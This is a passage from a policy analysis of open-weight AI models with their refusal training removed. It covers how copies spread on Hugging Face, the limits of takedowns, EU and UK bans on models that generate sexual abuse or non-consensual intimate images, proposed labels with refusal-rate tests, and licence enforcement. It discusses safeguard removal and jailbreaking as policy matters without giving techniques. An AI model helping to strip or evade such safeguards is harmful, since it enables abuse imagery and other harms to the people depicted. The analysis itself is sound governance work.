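10a Labs has the most detailed evidence on what happens after a stripped model goes online. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked every upload by 15 prolific accounts. It then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidate pages and filter out the irrelevant ones, about 30% of the total. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original.

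These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand or measured how many stripped models the search missed. 10a Labs also counted pages, so it may have counted the same weights more than once.

The number of copies per original also varies widely. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The other originals averaged about two, and some presumably had none. A platform that quickly deletes an obscure model may well remove the only public copy, but once a popular model has been online for a few weeks, deleting the original page leaves several copies available.

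Repackaging is concentrated in far fewer accounts than safeguard removal is. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published original stripped models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Three re-sharing accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies. A platform would reduce the supply more by acting against a few accounts like B's than by pursuing hundreds like A's.

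Such action would have drawbacks. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, only a small part of them stripped, so closing it would mostly affect people who want harmless models. The platform could instead tell the account's owner to stop converting models labelled as uncensored, but others might then take over the work, since compression is largely automatic. The largest re-sharer's public request system has about 3,000 discussions, which suggests that many people would look for a replacement.

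The second-largest account, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed it. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere, which is likely given how widely re-sharers duplicate each other's sources. But it does not say how many remained available, so it is unclear from this case how much harder the models became to find.

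Civitai's ban is better evidence of how users respond. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them. They began planning on the chat service Discord when Civitai first indicated its rules would change, and the effort grew once it announced the ban. Civitai had also promised the original uploaders that it would wait a short time before removing the models.

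That notice was fair to the uploaders, but it gave everyone else time to make copies. A platform could limit this copying by hiding a model from the public while its owner appeals. Hosts could also share the fingerprints of files they have removed, which would help them block exact copies but not altered ones. Neither measure would help much if another host were willing to carry the models.

Removing stripped models can still reduce casual use, even if some copies survive. 10a Labs found that new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, before the surge in newly stripped models that November, and coincided with the growth of Ollama. This suggests that convenience affects how many people use these models, though it is only a correlation and general interest in AI was growing too.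 If so, removing the models from the libraries that are easiest to use would deter some people. A determined criminal would still try another site, so hosts are better placed to limit opportunistic abuse than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### One company as gatekeeper

Having few platforms makes regulation easier but gives each platform more power. If a host faces a large penalty for leaving a dangerous model online and none for deleting a harmless one, it will tend to delete too much. Security testers, novelists and dissidents would then lose access to models they can lawfully use. Rules that require hosts to explain removals and allow appeals, as in the EU, make such mistakes easier to correct.

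The question of power has become more pressing because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia's chips. The announcement also mentions improving safety and model evaluation, but it makes no commitment about models with their safeguards removed.

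Nvidia publishes its own models, so if it bought Hugging Face, it would be deciding which of its competitors' models were too dangerous to host. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals, according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A legal duty to remove dangerous models could give such an owner a pretext for excluding a competitor, unless an outside body could review its decisions.

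Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed as of 4 December. The companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Regulators could ask Nvidia to commit to publishing its removal rules and allowing independent appeals as a condition of approval.

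## The case for banning models built for sexual abuse imagery

A platform that deletes a model under its own rules can change those rules, and other platforms may never adopt them. Some lawmakers have therefore made it illegal to supply certain models. The offence is complete once the supplier makes the model available, whatever a downloader later does with it, so the authorities do not have to find a user like C.

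The case for a ban is strongest for models built to make sexual images of children. Almost nobody outside law enforcement has a lawful use for the output, so a ban affects honest users very little. A general-purpose model is harder to condemn because novelists and security testers also use such models. Models built to make sexual images of identifiable adults fall in between, since the person's consent can make the images lawful.

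AI-generated child sexual abuse material is increasing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the National Crime Agency. The IWF also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures don't show which models people used, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the material came from models with their safeguards removed.

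### The EU's two new bans

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added two practices to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited uses of AI. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include them. The Council and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

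Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an existing picture.

Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. An exception applies where national law provides a "without right" defence, for example for police work.

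Point (ba) lists images, video and audio, and the 2011 directive mostly defines abuse material by what it visually depicts. A language model like A's, which can only write, would therefore probably fall outside both bans, even if it wrote sexual stories about real people. The bans matter more if A has removed the safeguards from an image generator.

### Two ways to break the bans

A supplier breaks either ban if making the forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". This covers, for example, a "nudification" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A supplier who wants to allow consensual images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, according to recital 12 of the regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

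A supplier with no such purpose can also break the bans by being careless. This happens when two conditions hold together:

- The system's design, training or capabilities make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that comes to light.

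Recital 12 lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data and filtering requests and outputs, so removing the refusals is not in itself a breach. The stripped model might still be unable to make sexual images if the original developer kept them out of the training data. But if A's image generator readily undresses people in photographs and A has added no other protection, it seems to meet both conditions, even if A advertises it for fashion design. Some unmodified models may also meet them, since seven of the nine that AI Forensics tested undressed a person on request.

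The second route's requirements for the original developer are less clear. If removing refusals counts as a "significant technical modification", the developer does not have to guard against it. If it doesn't count, because it is now so cheap and automated, the developer may have to prevent something that nobody yet knows how to prevent. However, Recital 12 calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example.

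The bans also cover use, but only by a "deployer" who intends to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so C, working alone at home, would face ordinary criminal law instead. EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to extend that law to AI-generated abuse material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

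### Whether a file of weights is an AI system

Both bans apply to an "AI system", but A may have uploaded only weights. According to Recital 97 of the original AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. On this reading, A has supplied a model and has not broken Article 5, even if the model's purpose is obvious.

Other parts of the Digital Omnibus support this reading. The new Article 4a refers to "AI systems and models", and the amended Article 25 lists AI systems and AI models separately. The legislators evidently could have named models in the bans too, but they wrote only "AI system".

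The main argument against the narrower reading is that it would make the bans very easy to avoid. The maker of a nudification tool could publish the weights and leave each user to add a free program that runs them. Recital 12 gives this argument some support, because data cleaning and refusal training happen during model training, before anyone builds an interface. Its wording also implies that some suppliers will release their systems as open source. However, an open-source release can include an interface, and a system can contain a model with trained refusals, so the recital is also consistent with the narrower reading.

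The narrower reading fits the text better, so the outcome may depend on how much the uploader supplies along with the weights. A website that undresses people in photographs is clearly an AI system, as is a demonstration that runs in a visitor's browser. A download that bundles the weights with a program and a simple interface probably is too, but the weights alone probably are not. The small add-on files that adapt an existing image generator to draw one real person are even less likely to count, because they do nothing without the generator.

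The Commission has not clearly settled the question. Its guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the new bans existed, and are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A July 2026 overview by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists newer guidance on high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on the new bans. As of 5 December, the bans had applied for only three days, so the courts had had almost no chance to interpret them.

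Whether Article 5 covers bare weights will affect hosts as well as uploaders, because the Digital Services Act's removal duty applies only to illegal content. If Article 5 doesn't cover them, a victim who reports a nudification model will have to find another law that makes the model illegal.

Hobbyists may also fall outside the bans, which cover "placing on the market". The AI Act defines this as the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can be commercial, but an individual sharing a file for fun may not be acting commercially. B might also argue that A had already placed the system on the market, so re-sharing it was not a first supply. An open-source licence would not help A or B, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

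### The UK's offences

The UK has avoided having to define an AI system. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The word "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of weights. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and applies whether or not the supplier acts commercially.

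Liability depends on what each person in the chain did and knew. B would have a defence if B could prove that they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it. This defence covers only possession and supply, so A could not use it against a charge of adapting the model. A host that did not know what it was storing commits no offence if it removes the file promptly after finding out.

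Purpose is the harder part to prove. The thing must be "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The House of Lords settled this wording in March 2026 through amendments that the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, described as minor drafting changes (Hansard, 2026). If A removed every refusal from a general image generator, A could say the aim was to make it answer everything, and that abuse images were only one of many things it could produce. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against someone who trained a model on abuse images or advertised it to people looking for them.

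The UK offence covers bare weights and hobbyists, both of which the EU bans may miss. Only the EU bans clearly cover careless suppliers, though.

The UK offence was also not yet in force in the August 2026 text on the government's legislation website. The same was true of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*'s equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland, and of a new offence of running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. That offence carries up to ten years in prison.

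A separate offence covering generators of fake intimate images has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, adapts or supplies one can go to prison for up to three years. A model counts as supplied "for use as" such a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier intended that use. A court could therefore look at the model's name, its sample pictures and the site where the supplier posted it. Suppliers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent, which a supplier who deliberately removed the model's refusals would find difficult to prove.

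Users commit a different crime in England and Wales, where creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026. This kind of law is more common than a ban on tools. Bailie (2026) compares several countries in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, and finds that many punish people who share sexual deepfakes, while a smaller but growing number punish those who create or request them. In South Korea, creating one can lead to seven years in prison.

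### US state laws

Some US states also hold people other than the image's maker liable. In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. As in the UK, it would be hard to apply this description to a general-purpose image generator without refusals.

California relies on civil claims. A law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 lets victims of deepfake pornography sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid it. The law also puts pressure on companies that keep providing services to deepfake pornography sites after receiving evidence of what the sites do. Hosts of model files could still invoke Section 230, and someone who modifies a model might raise the First Amendment, though a tool that only makes abuse images would be a poor test case for free speech.

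### Objections to the EU bans

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital-rights network and eight other organisations, accepts that the harms are severe but criticises the bans as rushed. The AI Act already requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, but legislators added these two bans outside that process. EDRi warns that the ban on intimate images could affect sex workers, sexual health information, security testing and general-purpose systems, and could encourage companies to filter too much. It argues that developers should not be liable merely because someone else can jailbreak or adapt their system.

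The second route partly addresses that last concern, because a developer with adequate safeguards is not in breach when a determined user gets past them. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. But the article itself requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output. A developer of open-weight models, whose safeguards others can remove, cannot be sure which standard a regulator will apply.

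Testing is also difficult, because checking whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material means trying to generate it, and succeeding may be a crime. Under Recital 13, the EU ban should not prevent such testing where national law offers a defence. In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act* protects the police, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate testing defence for approved organisations. Independent researchers without approval would be taking a serious risk. Tests involving adult images are easier to do lawfully, since researchers can use pictures of people who do not exist.

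### Whether the approach could extend to malware or weapons

Bans based on purpose already exist for hacking tools. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who supply a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, intending it to be used in a crime. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers suppliers who believe a tool is likely to be used in such a crime. A legislature could extend these rules to a model trained to write ransomware and sold on a criminal forum.

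The EU's second route would be much harder to extend to malware. Nearly any capable coding model without refusals can foreseeably and repeatedly produce malware. Security testers use the same programs lawfully, so a regulator could not classify the output just by looking at it, and a ban would take the tools away from testers as well as criminals. Lawmakers could exempt approved testers, but suppliers would then have to check who their customers were, which an anonymous public download does not allow.

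Weapons that can cause mass casualties are a better candidate, because few people need detailed help making them. A legislature could require any publicly shared model to keep its refusals on a short list of such subjects and let modifiers remove the rest. The Australian standard already pushes modifiers to keep refusals on terrorism and child abuse.

Even a short list would be hard to apply. A police officer can usually recognise an abuse image, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a page of virology would help someone make a weapon. Vaccine researchers may also need the same page.

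## The case for requiring labels

A labelling rule would spare lawmakers from deciding which virology information is too dangerous. One developer could publish a model with its refusals removed, and another could compress and re-share it, as long as both disclosed the removal. People who remove safeguards for novelists or security testers could continue to do so openly, and the law would penalise only those who hid the change.

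The duty would require A to disclose little more than A already knows. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that duties on open-source developers should follow their actual knowledge and control, and should not broadly require them to police downstream use. Slater's main example is a California law on age checks, but the principle suits labels well because A certainly knows that the refusals are gone, even though A can't know what C will do with the model.

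A label would not stop C, who wanted a model without refusals, but it would help everyone else who handles the file.

### Whom a label would serve

Suppose a shop wants a free model to answer customers' questions and picks B's copy because it runs on a cheap machine. The model's answers about deliveries and refunds would not reveal that it doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the shop might find out only when a customer asked it for something illegal. The shop could also get a weakened model indirectly, since hobbyists often merge models, and a merged model may refuse less if one of the models used to make it was A's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that long supply chains like this make it easier for one person to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is accountable.

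A hosting site would use the label to sort uploads. Hugging Face now holds over 3 million models, too many for moderators to test by hand. With a standard label, it could keep models whose safeguards have been removed out of its recommendations, or check those models first against its rules on terrorism and child abuse material.

If the police seized C's computer, they would find B's file and would need to know which model it was and how it had been modified since its release. A label would provide both facts without forensic work. It would also help the passer-by's lawsuit by naming the original model, which a court would need for Hacker and Holweg's comparison test. B could no longer claim not to have known that the refusals had been removed, because the file B received would have been labelled.

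### What the label would contain

A workable duty could require anyone who publishes a model after deliberately removing its safeguards to state:

- the original model's name, version and developer
- the fact that the safeguards were removed on purpose, and any subjects the model still refuses
- how often the original and the modified model each refused a standard set of harmful requests
- the modifier's name or pseudonym, a way to contact them, and the date

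Anyone who re-shared the model would have to keep the label and add a line describing their own changes. Letting modifiers use pseudonyms would ease the free-speech objection to naming them.

The refusal test is the most demanding item, but it is worth including because "safeguards removed" can describe anything from a model that still refuses to discuss weapons to one that refuses nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also lists re-testing after modification among its remedies for safeguard removal. All modifiers would have to use the same test, or they could choose whichever questions suited them. Fifty randomly chosen requests would be enough to tell a typical stripped model from a typical intact one. If a model complied with 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and with 200 requests it would be under 6.

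If B re-shares a compressed copy of A's model, B should not have to repeat the test done on A's version, because that would burden harmless re-sharers. But compression can itself weaken safeguards, so B should state in the entry that the results are for A's version.

In the hypothetical case, the finished label might look like this. The model's name, the dates and the test results are invented.

| Item | A's entry | B's added entry |
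|---|---|---|
| Original model | Example-32B, version 1.0, from the original developer | Same |
| Made from | The developer's own release | A's version of 1 March |
| Change | Refusal training deliberately removed; no subjects kept | Compressed from 64 to 16 gigabytes; refusals not restored |
| Refusal test (200 harmful requests) | Original refused 176; this version refused 18 | Not retested |
| Published by | Account "A", with a contact address, 1 March | Account "B", with a contact address, 4 March |
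| File fingerprint | Code for A's file | Code for B's file |

When A deletes the upload a week later, B's copy still shows where it came from, but only if the label is copied along with the model. A link to A's page would stop working once the page was gone, so the label should be inside the model file where the format allows it, and otherwise in a text file beside it.

### What people already record

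Much of this could go on the model card, the text file shown as a model's page on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card should describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training, and test results. A separate field names the model or models it was made from. The site then displays the source on the page and classifies the new model as a fine-tune (a model someone has trained further), an adapter (a small add-on), a merge, or a compressed version. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar feature, a family tree of models, on another hosting site.

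None of these categories shows that someone removed a model's safeguards. A's model and the hospital's medical model could both appear as fine-tunes of the same original. Uploaders can add a custom tag such as "uncensored", but they choose the wording and decide whether to include a card at all. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells students that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

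A labelling system would take little new engineering. Hugging Face could add a field for removed safeguards to its model cards, which already have a structured place for test results. Hugging Face also advises people who re-share compressed copies to link them to their source through an existing field. Many software libraries fill in parts of the card automatically when someone uploads a model, so compression software could copy the original model's label into the compressed copy's card without any work by the person sharing it.

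Firms keep similar records for their own use. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program, which lets a company quickly check whether it is using one with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for AI models, and CycloneDX can record a component's ancestors. The shop could copy A's label into its inventory, but the inventory would be only as complete and accurate as the information the supplier passed on.

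Digital signatures address a different weakness: anyone can edit a text file. A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Hugging Face lets users sign the changes they upload, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing whole models in 2025. If A signed the label separately from the weights, B could compress the model and still pass on A's signed label intact. If A signed only the weights, the signature would not match the compressed model, because compression changes the file. Neither signature shows that the label is true, since A could sign a false one.

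Some modifiers must already disclose that they changed something. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers of open-weight models use, requires anyone who distributes modified files to include a prominent notice in each one saying that they changed it. The notice does not have to describe the change, so both A and the hospital could comply by writing "I modified these weights".

### Why marks on AI-generated content are different

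Several governments now require a different kind of label, on the pictures, recordings and text that AI produces. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on some content and hidden labels in the file.

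These marks help viewers learn that a machine made a picture, but they give no information about what the machine would refuse to make. Article 50(2) requires marks even from an image generator with all its refusals intact, and a generator without refusals could comply fully by marking every picture.

The EU duty in Article 50 also applies to systems rather than general-purpose models, although the Commission's guidelines encourage model providers to build in marking, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. William Fry, another law firm, says a system's provider may rely on marking built into the model but remains responsible for proving compliance. A firm that builds on someone else's model therefore has a legal reason to ask whether the marking still works, but no similar legal reason to ask about refusals.

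California has gone further in connecting content marks to the sharing of models. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly hosting a generative system that fails to add the required hidden marks. SB 1000 (text published by CalMatters, 2026) took effect on 30 September 2026 and removed the threshold of one million monthly users that had limited the marking duty to large providers, so a hobbyist's image generator can now be covered. A's language model probably has nothing to mark, because the duty applies only to images, video and audio.

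California's rules still offer useful models for a labelling duty. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop offering it. Developers do not have to monitor licensees, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A host that learned of a missing label could give B a similar deadline to restore it. The 2025 law also bars large online platforms from knowingly removing information about a picture's origin, much as a labelling law would bar B from removing A's label.

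Hosts may start asking for labels even if no law requires them. In August The Build, a software blog, predicted that hosting sites would respond to the California rules with blunt measures, such as accepting weights only when the uploader vouches for them. If a site has to ask every uploader whether a model adds hidden marks, it could easily ask about refusals on the same form.

### The nearest bill

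No law or pending bill appears to require a label on a model because someone removed its safeguards, though there may be a little-noticed state bill that does. In the EU, some people or companies that modify models may have to document their changes, depending on whether they count as providers under the AI Act.

The closest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer introduced in March. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules for large AI models. The provider of a covered model derived from another covered model would have to link to the original's disclosures, if the original complied with the rules, and follow the rules for any significant change. The required information, which is close to the label in the table, would include an overview of past edits and the model's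 precautions for risky questions, such as those about biological weapons or cybersecurity. The House sent the bill to a committee on 26 March, according to ConductAtlas.

A would probably escape it, because "fully open-source" models are exempt. The bill does not define the phrase, and a model with published weights but secret training data is arguably not fully open. Even then, both A and the original developer would have to meet one of the bill's criteria to be covered. Most of these concern size, such as 10 million monthly users or downloads. Another covers models of any size that perform well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. This criterion might cover a capable stripped model.

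A labelling law would do better to exempt harmless changes to a model than to exempt every model under an open licence. Exempting open-source software often makes sense. Slater describes how California amended its age-check law to exempt operating systems that anyone may copy and modify, because volunteer projects often have no user accounts through which to ask people's ages. But the same exemption in a labelling law would excuse most of the people the law was meant to cover.

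### Labels as advertising

Many modifiers already advertise that their models lack refusals, which is how Sokhansanj found those models. Critics can object that a required label would guide people like C to the models they want, but it would reveal little to C that modifiers don't already advertise.

The test results are more of a problem because, if every stripped model carried a comparable score, a user could sort the models and download the one that refuses the fewest harmful requests. Hosts could reduce this risk by displaying a broad band, such as "refuses fewer than one in five harmful requests", and giving exact figures only to researchers and investigators. They could also let users exclude labelled models from a search without letting them list only those models. A determined user could get round that by comparing the results with and without labelled models, but most casual users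 would not bother.

A legal requirement would be useful even though many modifiers already advertise their changes, because an advertisement rarely includes everything the shop or the police need, such as the exact version of the original model. B also has no duty to repeat the advertisement.

### Penalties that discourage labelling

By labelling a model, an uploader also admits that its safeguards have been removed. If hosts deleted every labelled model, or courts treated the label as proof of negligence, the uploader would do better to leave it off. Suppose a labelled model is always deleted, while an unlabelled one has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, in which case the uploader loses the upload and pays a fine. If keeping the model online is worth $1,000 to the uploader, labelling costs $1,000, while not labelling costs on average $100 plus a tenth of the fine. Labelling is then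 the less expensive choice only if the fine exceeds $9,000. A much smaller fine would be enough if labelled models could stay online, though how well any fine works depends on whether anyone can detect a missing label.

The law should treat an honest label better than silence. It could bar courts from treating a label alone as proof of negligence, but it could not guarantee that every labelled model would stay online, because some would break other rules. In Australia, for example, a label stating that the modifier had removed a model's refusals on terrorism would be good evidence that the modifier had broken the host's terms. People who modify the most dangerous models would still have reason to hide the changes, so a labelling duty would work best for the models that cause the least concern.

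### Safeguards weakened by accident

A labeling duty that depends on intent would miss models whose refusals weakened by accident. *Open Technical Problems* cites experiments in which further training with no harmful aim made safe models produce harmful output. A model that a hospital trained further, for example, might answer questions that the original refused, and a firm choosing a model would care about that even if nobody intended it.

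Requiring everyone to test for weakened refusals would close this gap but bring back the burden on harmless modifiers. A better solution would be a field on every model card with standard answers: safeguards deliberately removed, weakened, unchanged or not tested. The hospital could truthfully choose "not tested" in a few seconds, and the shop would know to run its own test. Only people who had deliberately removed safeguards, or who knew their changes had weakened them, would have to disclose more. Hosts could test the most popular models themselves, which would cover a large share of downloads.

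## Whether licence terms bind people who remove safeguards

Without waiting for legislation, a developer can use a model's licence to require people to label versions with the safeguards removed, or to forbid making them. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the list of forbidden uses that came with its Llama 2 model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warn policymakers not to rely on such terms because US courts may not enforce them.

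### What the licences forbid

Most popular models do not come with an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users must not do with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21% had such a policy, and about 61% had a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

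Large developers have been moving towards permissive licences. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) still listed custom licences for models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), Meta and Google. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced Apache 2.0 terms for a model family that previously had a prohibited use policy. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026.

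Terms can change from one release to the next, so each row of the table describes a single release and may not apply to newer models. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that in October Meta released a stronger open model, Muse Spark Open, and Mistral announced Mistral Large 4.

| Release | Licence | Restricts uses? | Forbids removing safeguards? | What must go with modified copies? | Can the developer terminate it for misuse? |
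|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (Meta, 2024) | Custom | Yes | Yes | The whole agreement | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No | No | Licence text and notices | No |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No | No | Licence text and notices | No |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Not in the licence | No | Licence text and notices | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | MIT | No | No | Licence text and copyright notice | No |
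| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | No | No | Licence text and notices | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No | No | Licence text and notices | No |

Llama 3.2 is the only model in the table whose terms directly address A's conduct. Its use policy forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to follow a use policy. Under the Llama 3 clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta may end the agreement if someone breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it.

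DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which included use restrictions. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Chae and colleagues write that DeepSeek applies its own licence to the models it did not distil from others, but this is not true of R1.

Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licence nor the model cards mention it. A developer cannot easily add such a policy to Apache 2.0 in a separate document. As Chae and colleagues explain, the licence grants broad rights to use and change the work, lists all the conditions for passing it on, and does not require anyone to accept further terms. If Alibaba accused a user of breaking the policy, the user could reply that the licence had already allowed the use.

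### Restrictions that travel with copies

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are the best-known attempt to make use restrictions follow a model from one person to the next. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued that developers could turn ethical guidelines into enforceable licence terms that would work alongside legislation. A typical RAIL licence lists forbidden uses, and anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same list on the next recipient. The BLOOM language model and the Stable Diffusion image generator were both released under such licences.

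McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that around 40,000 software and model repositories, including Llama 2, had adopted licences with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023. They warned that the many different lists of restrictions could confuse users, and called for standard clauses that developers could adapt to fields such as medicine.

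RAIL licences usually restrict what people do with a model rather than how they change it. One early Stable Diffusion licence, for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice. Someone could therefore remove every refusal from a RAIL-licensed model and still comply, provided that they attached the list of forbidden uses and didn't break it. Anyone who later used the model for a forbidden purpose would be in breach. A developer who wants to stop people from removing safeguards needs a separate term banning it, as in Llama 3.2.

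A model whose licence forbids certain uses does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open-source software, which does not allow licences to restrict what the software is used for. The model may also lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

If copyright protects the weights, the developer is in a strong position, because nobody may copy or adapt them without permission. Someone who breaks a condition of the licence loses that permission and infringes the copyright. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open-source software licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The developer could also act against someone who never agreed to the licence, because copyright applies to everyone.

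Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably does not protect model weights. US law requires a human author, but people only choose the data and the training method, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and said that the person who writes the prompt is often not the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think a developer has no more direct control over individual weights than that person has over the result. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and they see weights as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

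One counter-argument comes from ordinary software, which usually reaches customers as strings of ones and zeros that no programmer typed. A US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright covers those strings. Henderson and Lemley answer that a computer translates them from code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. Their answer on authorship is good, but a court impressed by the effort and judgment that go into training might still find enough human creativity for copyright.

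A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data or in the program that runs the model. The first claim is weak if the developer collected whatever it could find on the web. Arguing that the model stores the works it learned from is also risky for the developer, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument. People can easily avoid the second claim by running the weights with other programs.

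Chae and colleagues agree that copyright in weights is unlikely, and note that there is no settled precedent. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes the opposite and treats breaking a model's licence as a violation of the developer's rights. But it is mainly a survey of ways to trace copied models, and does little to answer the legal objection.

Two European rulings address whether AI models contain copies of other people's works, which does not determine whether developers hold copyright in their models' weights. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) summarises both. A London court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs without proof that it stored them. A Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics.

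### Whether A made an enforceable contract

Without copyright, the developer must show that A agreed to the terms. On Meta's official download pages, people have to click to accept the terms, and US courts usually treat that as a contract. Courts are more sceptical of terms that sit behind a link, and ask whether the user had reasonable notice of them. Alibaba would probably struggle to enforce its usage policy as a contract, because people can download Qwen without seeing any mention of the policy.

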